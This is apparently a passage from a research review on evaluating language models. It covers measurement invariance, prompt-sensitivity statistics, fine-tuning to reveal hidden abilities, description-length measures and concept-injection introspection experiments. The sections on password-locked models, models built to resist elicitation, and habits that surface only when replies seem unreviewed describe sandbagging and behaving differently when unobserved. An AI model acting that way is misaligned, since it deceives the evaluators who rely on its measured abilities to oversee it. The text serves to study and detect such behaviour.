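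Refusals on 1.6 percent of attempts also lowered Claude Opus 5.5's strict score from 67.4 to 63.0 percent, although a refusal does not show that the model lacks the ability.

### Do the items stay equally hard?

Comparing a model's scores in two contexts assumes that the test works the same way in both. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give a formal definition from 1993:

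F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y).

X is the score, ξ the ability the test is meant to measure, g the group being tested, and F the distribution of scores. The equation holds if test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. In a test of context effects, g can stand for the context.

A simpler model shows how invariance can fail. Let the score on item i be

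X<sub>i</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>i</sub>ξ + noise.

If a translation lowers α<sub>i</sub> by 10 points, every model's score drops by 10 points and the gaps between models stay the same. If it halves λ<sub>i</sub>, a 20-point gap between two models shrinks to 10, even though neither model's ability has changed. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to test for invariance before comparing people with language models, and they raise the same concern about comparing models with each other.

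Item response theory is one way to run such a test. It uses the success curve that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues adopted for capability, with an optional term for guessing:

P = c + (1 − c) · σ(a(θ − b)).

θ is again ability and b difficulty, while the steepness, a, is called discrimination because it shows how sharply an item separates strong models from weak ones. The new term, c, is the chance that a very weak model answers correctly. The simplest version sets a to 1 and c to 0, leaving only ability and difficulty. Software looks for the values that best fit a table of right and wrong answers from many models. If the test is invariant, each item should have the same a, b and c in every context.

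In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (November 2026), Dhar, Peng and Søgaard gave 102 models the same 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models the same 400 multiple-choice questions in seven. They fitted item response curves separately for each language, then measured how closely the order of the items agreed across languages, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and values near 0 mean no agreement.

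| Item property | Mathematics | Multiple choice, by subject area |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.52 | 0.52 to 0.66 |
| Guessing | 0.41 | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| Discrimination | 0.18 | 0.17 to 0.28 |

An item that is hard in one language tends to be hard in others, but an item that separates strong models from weak ones in English may not do so in Swahili. Difficulty was more consistent across languages for science questions than for other subjects.

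Dhar and colleagues then looked for items whose difficulty relative to the rest changed between languages, which psychologists call differential item functioning. They used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages as anchors to align each language's scale with English. After this alignment, 48.3 percent of the other mathematics problems and 31.8 percent of the other multiple-choice questions differed significantly in difficulty from English. For a model with an even chance on an item, the probability of success changed by about 22 percentage points on average, and by about 38 points on the items that differed significantly.

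Those shares exclude the anchors. If no anchors would have been flagged, the shares of all items would be closer to 36 and 24 percent. The alignment also removes any loss that affects all items equally, so the method can't show whether the models are less able in Swahili overall.

When an item becomes harder for most models in a different context, that is an item-by-context effect. A poor translation may cause it, and it need not change which models are better. Dhar and colleagues used the simplest curve to select half the items in one language. The models' ranking on those items correlated with their ranking on the full test in another language at about 0.95 for mathematics and 0.88 for multiple choice. All of their models have fewer than 20 billion parameters, and different items might be hard for stronger models.

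### How large the effects are

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) measured how much results change when the prompt stays the same. They ran each of 12 models 30 times on six tasks, and did the same for 10 reasoning strategies on one model, GPT-4.1 Nano. The strategies ranged from asking directly to searching through many partial solutions. About three-quarters of the variance in scores came from identifiable sources, mainly the difficulty of the items and differences in which tasks and items suited each model or strategy.

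Differences between whole runs accounted for only 1.2 percent of the variance among strategies and 0.6 percent among models. Individual answers may still have varied, because if a model gets different items wrong each time, the changes cancel in the run's average and count toward the unexplained variance, which was about 25 percent. Small differences between runs can also reverse a close comparison. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, the best strategy beat its nearest rival in only 77 percent of runs. The variation remained when Potatmitis and colleagues set the temperature to zero. Improving the prompts and parsers raised average scores but didn't make them steadier.

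Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared the effect of prompts with the effect of subject matter. They used answers from 15 models to 100 questions in each of 57 subjects, with 100 versions of the prompt. For each pair of models they calculated

t = d / (s/√n),

where d is the average difference in accuracy, s the spread of that difference across units, and n the number of units. With prompts as the units, they could rank most of the models clearly. With subjects as the units, d was the same but s was larger, and three models could plausibly have ranked fourth. The comparison between models therefore depended more on the subject than on the prompt, and the result held when they used only 57 prompts.

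This is good evidence that averaging over many prompts gives a stable ranking. It is weaker evidence that a leaderboard using one prompt does, because the uncertainty due to prompts is ten times larger with one prompt than with an average over 100.

Messing also found that the prompt mattered little on the same benchmark, MMLU. He tested three models on 200 questions with four prompts, three temperatures and eight repeats. Differences between questions accounted for about 80 percent of the uncertainty in average accuracy, interactions between questions and models for 10.5 percent, and all prompt effects combined for 2.7 percent.

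Prompts have much larger effects on personality questionnaires. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) told 13 small open models to answer as one of five personas. They used five versions, all with the same meaning, of the persona description, the task instruction, the item and the symbols for the answer options, giving 5<sup>5</sup>, or 3,125, prompts per item.

They measured how far probability had to move along the five-point answer scale to turn one set of answers into another. If one prompt makes a model certain of 3 and another makes it choose 3 or 4 with equal probability, the distance is 0.5. On a standard personality test, two prompts for the same persona and item differed by between 0.5 and 1.05 on average, depending on the model. Schwager and colleagues then calculated what share of the explained variation came from the four changes that should make no difference:

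artefact share = R²<sub>wording</sub> / (R²<sub>wording</sub> + R²<sub>persona</sub>).

R² is the share of all variation that a component explains, and R²<sub>wording</sub> is the total for the four irrelevant components. If they explain 30 percent together and the persona explains 20 percent, the artefact share is 30/50, or 60 percent. This share was above 50 percent for many items, even in models with 14 billion parameters. Task instructions and option symbols usually had more effect than paraphrases. But the result depends on the choice of personas, and Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their personas may include too little about personality to produce distinct answers. Language can also shift psychometric scores, which differed from their English values by 5 to 20.2 percent in 43 of 112 subcategories in *AIPsychoBench* (2025).

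These findings are compatible. The MMLU studies average right and wrong answers over many questions, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. Schwager and colleagues examined probabilities one item at a time. Liu and Chu did the same and also found large template effects. Personality questions also have no right answer to keep the responses stable, so the study measured a propensity.

### Who chooses the contexts, and which score to report

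Every variance component depends on the contexts in the test. Messing left a fifth prompt out of his MMLU analysis because it didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before they gave one. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7 to 70 percent. Excluding the prompt was reasonable because he required every prompt to ask for the same answer format, but someone studying how models cope with careless users might want to include it.

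Kishore argues that the choice of prompts matters because paraphrases that change the task exaggerate the context effect, while near-identical ones hide it. He recommends using six to ten prompts and having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent before data collection. With only four prompts, his estimate of how much they differed in severity was 0.053, with a 95 percent interval from 0.016 to 0.996.

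Selecting contexts by their results also affects the score. Kelly and colleagues kept a variant only if at least one of seven models had failed it. This method suits a search for weaknesses, but its scores don't show how often models fail on ordinary simple questions. An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by choosing the contexts before testing, based on how people will use the model.

The mean over such a set is the best single estimate of ordinary performance, provided the evaluator also reports the score for each context. The best and worst scores depend heavily on how many contexts the evaluator tries. If the model-by-context variance is 20 and the contexts are equally hard on average, the best and worst scores will each be about 7 points from the model's true mean with ten contexts, and about 11 points from it with 100.

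Per-item measures of stability can make a weak model look robust, because an item that the model gets wrong with every template shows no variation. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* points out this problem and therefore also measures variation on just the items that the model solves with at least one template.

Whether a test distinguishes between models can depend on whether it scores their best or worst attempt. On the simple questions of Kelly and colleagues, all 18 models had at least a 98.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts at a family. Their chance of succeeding all 16 times ranged from 18.6 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 92.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

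## Can fine-tuning show whether an ability was already there?

If a model scores badly in every context a tester tries, it may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found the right prompt. Fine-tuning avoids the search for a prompt. The tester trains the model on a few examples of the task and then gives it new questions. If the model scores well, researchers often infer that it already had the ability, because so little training could hardly have taught it.

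Fine-tuning can show whether an ability was already there only if hidden abilities return after a little training and absent ones do not appear after the same amount. Most of the evidence concerns hidden abilities, because researchers can build models that have them.

### Abilities behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned capable models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Their default password, placed before and after the question, was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The password doesn't help with the task, so these password-locked models possess the ability under the reasonable-prompt criterion. A model's score with the password shows how much ability there is to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers to questions without the password.

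The locked models had about 7 billion weights. The table shows the four main tasks.

| Task | Source of the good answers | Examples needed | Result compared with the score with the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | GPT-4 | Often one | Close |
| Competition mathematics | GPT-4 | Often one | Close |
| Explaining errors in code | Reference explanations | A few | Well below |
| MMLU | Correct letters | A few hundred | Close |

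The training went through the same examples many times, so even a single example produced more than one small update. Still, a model can't learn to write programs from a single solved problem.

MMLU needed far more examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a single-letter answer is less informative than a whole program and easier to memorise. Memorisation may be the more important reason. A model guessing among four options would get all ten answers right about once in a million tries (0.25<sup>10</sup>), so ten answers are already enough to distinguish knowledge from guessing. But a model can also memorise ten letters during training without using what it knows about the subjects.

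On explaining errors in code, fine-tuning on examples from the strong model they had learned to imitate brought the models very close to their score with the password. So the ability was still there, but the reference explanations were apparently hard for them to copy.

Recovery also spread to material outside the training examples. Models trained on 512 examples from one area of mathematics did as well in the other areas as models trained on all of them. Training on some MMLU subjects usually restored performance on the others, though less evenly. In models locked on both programming and mathematics, training on one also helped with the other. This held even when each area had its own password, although those models were less firmly locked. This transfer is better evidence that the ability was already there than the small number of examples is. Answers to science questions contain almost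 no law or history, so a model that improves on law and history after training on them must be using knowledge it already had.

In one variant, language and notation replaced the password. The models solved mathematics problems well in English but badly in Spanish with plain-text formulas. Fine-tuning on a few good Spanish examples restored their performance, so the ability was no longer limited to one language and notation.

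### Poor examples and rewards

The quality of the examples matters more than the quantity. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often scored far lower than they did with the password, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues think this result weakens the conclusions of safety tests like Anthropic's, which checked Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier version of Claude. The problem is worse for abilities that exceed those of the people writing the examples.

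A tester who lacks good examples but can recognise good answers can use expert iteration, in which the model answers 640 problems, a program selects 64 of the best answers, and the model trains on those before trying again. Over 50 rounds, this recovered most of the hidden ability to write programs and explain errors in code, provided the locked model's ordinary answers were good enough to start with. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked models imitated Pythia-1B, which hardly ever solves a problem. If a model gets one problem in 10,000 right, a round of 640 attempts has only about a 6 percent chance of producing a correct answer to train on.

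### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

Researchers can also use password-locked models to compare fine-tuning with other ways of bringing out an ability. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and with activation steering, which alters the model's internal activity while it answers. The study used ordinary password-locked models and a new kind designed to resist elicitation.

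On multiple-choice questions, prompting revealed the real ability of both kinds of model, but steering did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning brought out the ability of the resistant models, so a tester who relied on prompts would have wrongly concluded that those models couldn't program. Combining methods also seemed to help, but Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever the tester has enough access to the model.

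Multiple-choice questions were the hardest case for fine-tuning in the earlier experiments, yet prompting was enough here. The two studies locked their models differently, so this doesn't show that prompting is generally better for such questions, but it does suggest trying both.

### Training a handful of weights

Another way to limit what training can teach is to change very few weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measured how much of the improvement from full fine-tuning remains under such a limit:

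share recovered = (s − s<sub>0</sub>) / (s<sub>full</sub> − s<sub>0</sub>).

Here s<sub>0</sub> is the score before training, s<sub>full</sub> is the score after training every weight, and s is the score after training only a few weights. If a model's score rises from 40 to 80 percent when every weight is trained, and from 40 to 60 percent when only a few are, the share is one half.

Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the gap between a model and its fully fine-tuned version, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 percent. Recovery followed an S-shaped logistic curve across several types of task, model sizes and model families. A hundred 16-bit numbers hold at most 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of plain text, which is far too little to store a large body of knowledge. But full fine-tuning may itself teach something new, so, unlike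 the score with a password, this measure doesn't show what share of a hidden ability has returned.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further. They trained an adapter, a small addition to a model whose original weights stay fixed. It changes a matrix of weights W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v<sub>1</sub>P<sub>1</sub> + … + v<sub>k</sub>P<sub>k</sub>)V<sup>T</sup>.

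U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions in W, the patterns it amplifies most. The P matrices are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the numbers v<sub>1</sub> to v<sub>k</sub>, which all the layers can share. The adapter can therefore only recombine patterns that are already prominent in the model.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91 percent on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, after Morris and colleagues trained 13 numbers (26 bytes). Their text gives its score before training as 76 percent, but their table of results gives 88.2 percent for this model and 76.0 percent for a smaller one, so the gain could be 15 points or only about 4. The improvement is clearer in the average over six mathematics benchmarks, which was 40.3 percent before training, 50.1 percent with 13 numbers trained and 55.2 percent with all 7.6 billion weights trained. By the formula above, training the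 13 numbers recovered 66 percent of the gap, but the scores before training and after full fine-tuning come from another study, so differences in the harness may have affected this figure.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style. It may have learned to write longer answers, which tends to help with mathematics. If so, training had roughly the same effect as prompting the model to think step by step.

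### Counting the bits

The number of trained weights only sets an upper limit on how much a model can learn. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate how much it did learn.

Their starting point is the model's loss on an example, −log<sub>2</sub> p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct answer. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of 2 bits, and a probability of 93 percent gives about 0.1 bits. Let ℓ<sub>i</sub> be the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L<sub>test</sub> the trained model's average loss on new examples. For n training examples, the excess description length is

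EDL = (ℓ<sub>1</sub> + ℓ<sub>2</sub> + … + ℓ<sub>n</sub>) − n · L<sub>test</sub>.

One measure adds up how much worse the model did on each training example than it would do on a new example after training. Suppose two models each train on 20 examples, and each model's loss falls from 2.0 bits to 0.1.

| | Loss on examples 1, 2, 3, …, 20 | Sum | EDL (sum minus 20 × 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate drop | 2.0, 0.1, 0.1, …, 0.1 | 3.9 | 1.9 bits |
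| Steady decline | 2.0, 1.9, 1.8, …, 0.1 | 21.0 | 19.0 bits |

Comparing scores before and after training can't distinguish these models, even though the second took in ten times as much information. We would expect the immediate drop if the first model already had the ability, because an example would then only have to show it which of its abilities to use. For instance, a model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reply "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and one example is enough to show which kind of reply the tester wants.

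Memorising the examples doesn't raise the EDL. Suppose the correct answers are random choices among four options. A model that gives each option a probability of one quarter starts with a loss of 2 bits per question. Its average loss on new questions can't fall below 2 bits, whatever it memorises, so the expected EDL is zero. Testers can check their measurements by shuffling the answers and training again.

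Donoway and colleagues also expect EDL per example to keep falling as the number of examples grows when training elicits an ability. With an immediate drop, total EDL stays at 1.9 bits, so the average is about 0.1 bits over 20 examples and 0.01 over 200. When training teaches an ability, they expect that the average may rise at first, because the model has to learn several parts before it can do the task. If a task has ten equally common parts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 29 examples on average to see all ten.

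*Bits That Count* (2026) applied EDL to several model families on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When models already had an ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough for them to reach a large share of their best performance. Teaching them a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

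This comparison needs independent evidence of what the models knew beforehand. Otherwise, the low EDL is the only evidence for the hidden ability that is supposed to explain it. Donoway and colleagues describe an experiment that provides such evidence. First teaching a model a skill such as multiplication, using operator notation, reduced the information it needed for a related task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This directly supports the claim that absent abilities take more training. But the model first learned a closely related skill, not the exact ability that the later examples called for. A low EDL may therefore mean that a model has most of the parts of an ability and still needs to put them together.

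Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, count bits differently. They look for the shortest program that brings a model to a chosen score:

C(δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ using model θ.

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or an adapter, and its length includes all of these in compressed form. On GSM8K, the models tested scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent before adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2 percent.

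They also tried to adapt a version of the smaller Olmo3-7B with random weights. Its best score was 1.1 percent, compared with 67.6 percent for the version with ordinary pretraining on text. So the programs alone couldn't have supplied the ability to solve these problems.

However, whether an ability counts as already there can depend on the score required. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4 percent with a program of about 1.2 million bits, about 275 times as long as the one that took it to 72.2 percent. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, levelled off only with programs of about 6 gigabytes. A model may therefore have most of an ability and still have a lot to learn before it reaches its best score. These lengths are only upper limits, because someone could find a shorter program.

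### New behaviour can be quick to learn

Rapid recovery is stronger evidence that an ability was already there if models without the ability rarely learn it as fast. Suppose 90 percent of hidden abilities return after ten examples. If 5 percent of absent abilities also appear that quickly, a successful test multiplies the odds that the ability was there by 18. If 45 percent do, it only doubles them. Nobody knows these percentages for real models, so a tester needs a comparison.

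Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, made such comparisons for propensities. They started with five pairs of models. In each pair, one model had a hidden bad habit, such as leaving out warnings about obvious dangers, and the other did not. The habit appeared only when the system prompt suggested that nobody would review the model's replies. Ten attempts to bring out the habits with special prompts produced them about equally often in both kinds of model.

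Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned each pair on 450 examples of the habit, without the system prompt that triggered it. When they trained 5 percent of the weights, the model with the hidden habit picked it up more strongly than the other model in all five pairs. The difference disappeared when they trained too few weights for either model to learn the habit, or so many that both learned it. Fine-tuning on the same 450 examples can therefore reveal a hidden habit or create a new one, depending on how many weights are trained.

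They also tested natural habits. For each habit, they trained a share of the adapter's weights, measured the habit's strength, and divided it by the strength after training all the weights. Earlier researchers had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hasn't, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When 5 percent of the weights were trained, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

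This matches the earlier search, but developers probably train models harder against abuse and drug advice than against false claims about code, so abuse and drug advice may be well suppressed instead of absent. Kane and colleagues' comparison using Gemma 3 27B partly avoids this problem. That model tends to express distress in long conversations, and teaching it to do so readily required training fewer weights than teaching it to answer in Greek or mention birds in almost every sentence. Developers have little reason to train against Greek answers or mentions of birds. Gemma also learned to express distress with a smaller share of its weights trained than two models from other families did.

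The results concern what models tend to do, and Gemma can presumably write Greek without any training. But tests of abilities need comparisons too. A tester can give the same examples to a similar model that lacks the ability, or train the same model on an unrelated task of similar difficulty. Both comparisons are imperfect, because models differ in how easily they learn and the difficulty of two tasks is hard to match.

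### Learning only the answer format

A model can also improve quickly by learning how to present its answers. Suppose a model has no knowledge of a subject and replies to four-option questions in full sentences, so the correct letter has a probability of only 1/64 as the first word of its reply, a loss of 6 bits. After one example, it replies with a single letter chosen at random, and the loss drops to 2 bits. Over 20 examples, the EDL is 4 bits, all from the first example. This pattern looks like elicitation, even though the model had no knowledge of the subject to elicit.

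Donoway and colleagues discuss this problem with a theoretical example. They recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, or converting answers to a standard form. In the invented case, a tester could compare only the probabilities of the four letters. The loss would then be 2 bits from the start, and the EDL would be zero.

Accuracy can also mislead when the marking program can't parse a model's correct answers. Training on one example may then raise the model's score from 0 to 90 percent, even though a better parser would have shown the ability without any training. Some of the very low starting scores that Vergara-Browne and colleagues report on GSM8K may have a similar cause, since their prompts were minimal.

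The password experiments are less open to this objection. Before locking their models, Greenblatt and colleagues trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, so that its answers would be real attempts at the task. The locked models had therefore already practised giving poor answers in roughly the right form. As a check, they fine-tuned the locked models on more of the weak model's answers. Scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks, even though these examples contained little worth copying. The gain was small next to the recovery from good examples, but a tester should still include such a check, because it gives a rough estimate of how much of the recovery has nothing to do with the content of the good answers.

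In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) count much of format learning as elicitation, since most models can already produce the required form. That is reasonable as long as the claim is only about the format. If a model has learned to answer questions with a letter, we still need to measure its accuracy on new questions to find out whether it can choose the right one.

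### The training method changes the answer

The amount of training a model needs also depends on the training method. Morris and colleagues reached 91 percent on GSM8K by training 13 numbers with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers on written solutions gave 83 percent. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95 percent and ordinary fine-tuning 84 percent. A tester using only written solutions might conclude that the model had to be taught, because that method needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to match reinforcement learning.

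Morris and colleagues' explanation is that a written solution includes many details that don't matter, such as its phrasing and layout, and training on it doesn't separate these from the parts worth learning. A reward that only marks the answer right or wrong provides at most one bit of information per attempt, but all of it is about whether the attempt succeeded.

EDL has the same problem, as Donoway and colleagues acknowledge. In the invented case, a setting that changes the weights only slightly after each example could turn the immediate drop into a steady decline, raising the EDL from 1.9 to 19 bits for the same model and examples. Comparisons between models therefore require the same training method, and even then one model may respond better to it than another. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach similar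 results. They mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining, but differences in design could also explain the gap.

Li and Liu show how much can depend on a single setting. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the trained model close to the original. If p<sub>0</sub>(y) is the original probability of an answer y and R(y) its reward, the best solution gives y a probability proportional to

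p<sub>0</sub>(y) · e<sup>R(y)/β</sup>,

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the correct answer starts at 1 percent and earns a reward of 1, while all other answers earn 0. With β = 1, its probability rises to about 3 percent. With β = 0.2, it rises to 60 percent. The improvement in the second case looks like a new ability, but training has only made an existing answer more common.

Li and Liu therefore propose asking whether the original model could produce the behaviour within a practical budget of attempts and computing. In this example, sampling the original model 100 times would give a 63 percent chance of seeing the correct answer at least once. Li and Liu call training elicitation if it makes answers that were already within practical reach more common, and creation if it makes available answers that were not. The boundary depends on the budget, so a behaviour that takes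 a million attempts may be within reach for one user but not another. Sampling is also of little use for multiple-choice questions, because a model can reach every correct letter by guessing.

### Planted and natural abilities

Password-locked models may make recovery look easier than it usually is. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that such a model can learn the simple rule of answering well if the password is present and badly otherwise. A little training may undo that rule, but an ability that depends on context for other reasons may not be controlled by such a simple rule. The models were also trained specifically on the hidden ability before or during the locking, so it was probably easier to recover than it would be in a model that had learned it incidentally.

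To test whether the lock was easy to undo because it was added last, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models of 18 million weights that were locked from the beginning. The models learned to apply sequences of simple functions to rows of digits. Without the password, half of the 32 functions did nothing. These models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned the functions first and the lock afterwards. They still needed few examples, but the task was very simple. In the models locked afterwards, training on more locking examples also made them harder to unlock. So the amount of training needed to restore an ability depends partly on how the model came to hide it, and a slow recovery doesn't necessarily mean that the model had less of the ability.

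Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results more informative about models that deliberately hide abilities than about ordinary failures to find a good prompt. A natural test would use a model that can solve a kind of problem in English but not in Swahili. A tester could count how many Swahili examples the model needs to learn to solve the problems in Swahili, then give the same examples to a second model that reads Swahili equally well but can't solve the problems in either language. If both improve at the same rate, the training probably taught the method, but if only the first improves quickly, it was probably drawing on what it could already do in English.

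## Do a model's internal states show abilities that its answers do not?

Researchers can look for a hidden ability by fine-tuning a model, but if they have access to its activations, they can instead examine those as it runs, without changing its weights. They sometimes find signs of the right answer even when the model then gives the wrong one. These signs may indicate an ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out, but a network can also contain information that it never uses.

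### Probes and the logit lens

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations. To find out whether a model registers that a sentence is about the past, for example, they would run it on thousands of labelled sentences, record the hidden state h at one layer, and fit

P(past) = σ(w · h + b).

Training adjusts only w and b, so the model itself doesn't change. This probe is linear because it adds up weighted activations. If it does well on new sentences, the layer contains information about the past in an easily readable form.

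The logit lens needs no training. A model normally converts only its last hidden state into scores for the possible next tokens, called logits, and then into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the hidden state at an earlier layer. Suppose that at layer 60 of 64 the lens gives "yes" a score of 3 and "no" a score of 1. Counting only those two words, "yes" has a probability of 88 percent. If the scores at the last layer are 1 for "yes" and 5 for "no", the probability of "yes" falls to 2 percent, and someone who saw only the answer would miss the earlier lean towards "yes".

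The logit lens can misread a layer whose activations aren't yet in the form the final step requires. The tuned lens, described in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026), adds a trained correction for each layer. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026), a trained lens detected attacks hidden in prompts that the plain logit lens missed.

### A concept injected into an earlier turn

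Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, used the logit lens to study whether a model can report that someone has tampered with its activations. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which has 64 layers. The experiment had four steps:

1. They compared the model's activations when a prompt asked it to talk about a concept, such as cats, with its activations when the prompt asked it to talk about anything. The main difference gave them a vector for the concept.
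2. They ran the model on a first turn of conversation, in which a user explains that a researcher may inject "thoughts" and a preset reply follows. During this turn they added the vector to the activations in layers 21 to 42. A transformer stores part of its processing of each token for later tokens to use, so the store now carried traces of the concept.
3. They removed the vector.
4. They added a second message, "Do you detect an injected thought in your previous message?", and the start of a reply, "The answer is". They then read off the probability that the next word was "yes".

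The text was identical with and without an injection, so any difference in the answer had to come from the stored activations. The model also couldn't detect the injection from its own writing, such as from repeated mentions of cats, because it hadn't written anything.

In some runs, the first message included a document arguing that language models can introspect. It explained how information travels from earlier tokens to later ones and quoted the abstract of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), in which Claude models sometimes noticed injected concepts. The table gives the probability of "yes", averaged over nine concepts.

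| | No injection | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Document on introspection | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The document raised correct detections by almost 40 points and false positives by 0.6. The model couldn't have learned from the document whether an injection had taken place, because it received the same document either way. Under the reasonable-prompt criterion of Greenblatt and colleagues, the model therefore already had some ability to report injections, but the plain question did not elicit it.

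### Twenty-four ways to ask

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues combined four descriptions of the intervention with six document options to make 24 prompts. The descriptions were a correct one, in which the researcher had altered activations; a false one, in which the researcher had fine-tuned the weights; a vague one about making a concept "more salient"; and a poetic one about echoes. Each prompt included either no document or one of five documents of similar length: the one on introspection, meaningless Latin-like filler, a poetic text about salience, a cheerful text about gardening, or a history of introspection in human psychology.

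Accuracy here is the average of the rate of "yes" answers with an injection and the rate of "no" answers without one, so guessing gives 50 percent. For the correct description with the document on introspection, accuracy is (39.9 + 99.2)/2, or about 70 percent. The table shows the three plainer descriptions.

| Description of the intervention | No document | Document on introspection | Best other document |
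|---|---|---|---|
| Altered activations (true) | 50% | 70% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned weights (false) | About 52% | 84% | 61% |
| A concept made "more salient" | 68% | 72% to 84% | 84% |

The false description worked at least as well as the true one, so the model apparently couldn't identify the kind of intervention.

Under the vague description, the meaningless filler helped most. One possible reason is that the researchers added the concept vector throughout the first message, which included the document, so a longer message left more traces for the model to detect when questioned later. This would explain why every document helped under that description. Filler also has no subject to compete with the injected concept, whereas a text about gardening might make gardening salient. But neither possibility explains why filler helped so little under the other two descriptions. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues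 suggest that talk of manipulating a model's internals triggers a trained habit of denying inner states, and that only a persuasive document overcomes it. Varying the filler's length would test the first possibility.

The vague question is also easier because it asks whether some concept seems "particularly salient", and the right answer is "yes" if an injected concept is still active. A model could therefore reach 84 percent without detecting that anyone had interfered with it.

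The prompts that worked for one model didn't always work for others. Under the correct description, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was 75.2 percent accurate with no document but 37.9 percent accurate with the document on introspection, largely because its rate of "yes" answers without an injection rose to 97 percent. These figures imply a rate of about 73 percent with an injection. The injection still affected the answers, but it made "yes" less likely, so a tester who reversed every answer would have scored 62 percent. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was 88.6 percent accurate with the same document, and most other documents worked about as well. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used only three versions of each concept vector for these larger models, compared with ten for the main one.

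### A signal that fades before the answer

In the main model, the logit lens showed no sign of detection until about layer 48, several layers after the last injected one. The gap between runs with and without an injection was widest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100 percent. The gap then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers, and it also shrank in the late layers of the larger models.

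In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found a similar pattern in two larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When these models answered "no" after an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in their middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than normal. A general push towards "yes" doesn't explain this increase, because injections lowered the ratio on simple questions whose answer is "no". However, "yes" can remain unlikely even after a large increase. If the ratio starts at 1 to 10,000, a thousandfold increase gives "yes" a probability of only about 9 percent.

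Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked which of the nine concepts they had injected. The model had to answer with a number from a list that they reshuffled between trials, so a mere tendency to say "cats" would not produce the right number. They measured mutual information, the amount by which knowing the injected concept reduces uncertainty about the model's choice:

I = H(choice) − H(choice | concept).

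H is uncertainty in bits, and its maximum for nine concepts is log<sub>2</sub> 9, or 3.17. At layer 62, the best prompt gave 1.66 bits of information about the concept. The correct description gave 1.05 bits with the document on introspection and 0.61 without it. So some information about the concept was present even under the prompt where yes-or-no accuracy was at chance.

The information varied by concept. With that document, layer 62 favoured "programming" 99.7 percent of the time when that was the injected concept, but also 43 percent of the time across all nine concepts. It almost never identified cats or bread.

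The reason the signal fades is unclear. Training on human feedback may discourage models from claiming unusual abilities, or "no" may be their default answer to an unfamiliar question. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) supports the first explanation for Gemma 3 27B. Removing a refusal-linked direction from its activations raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false positives from 0 to 7.3 percent.

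### How much of this is introspection?

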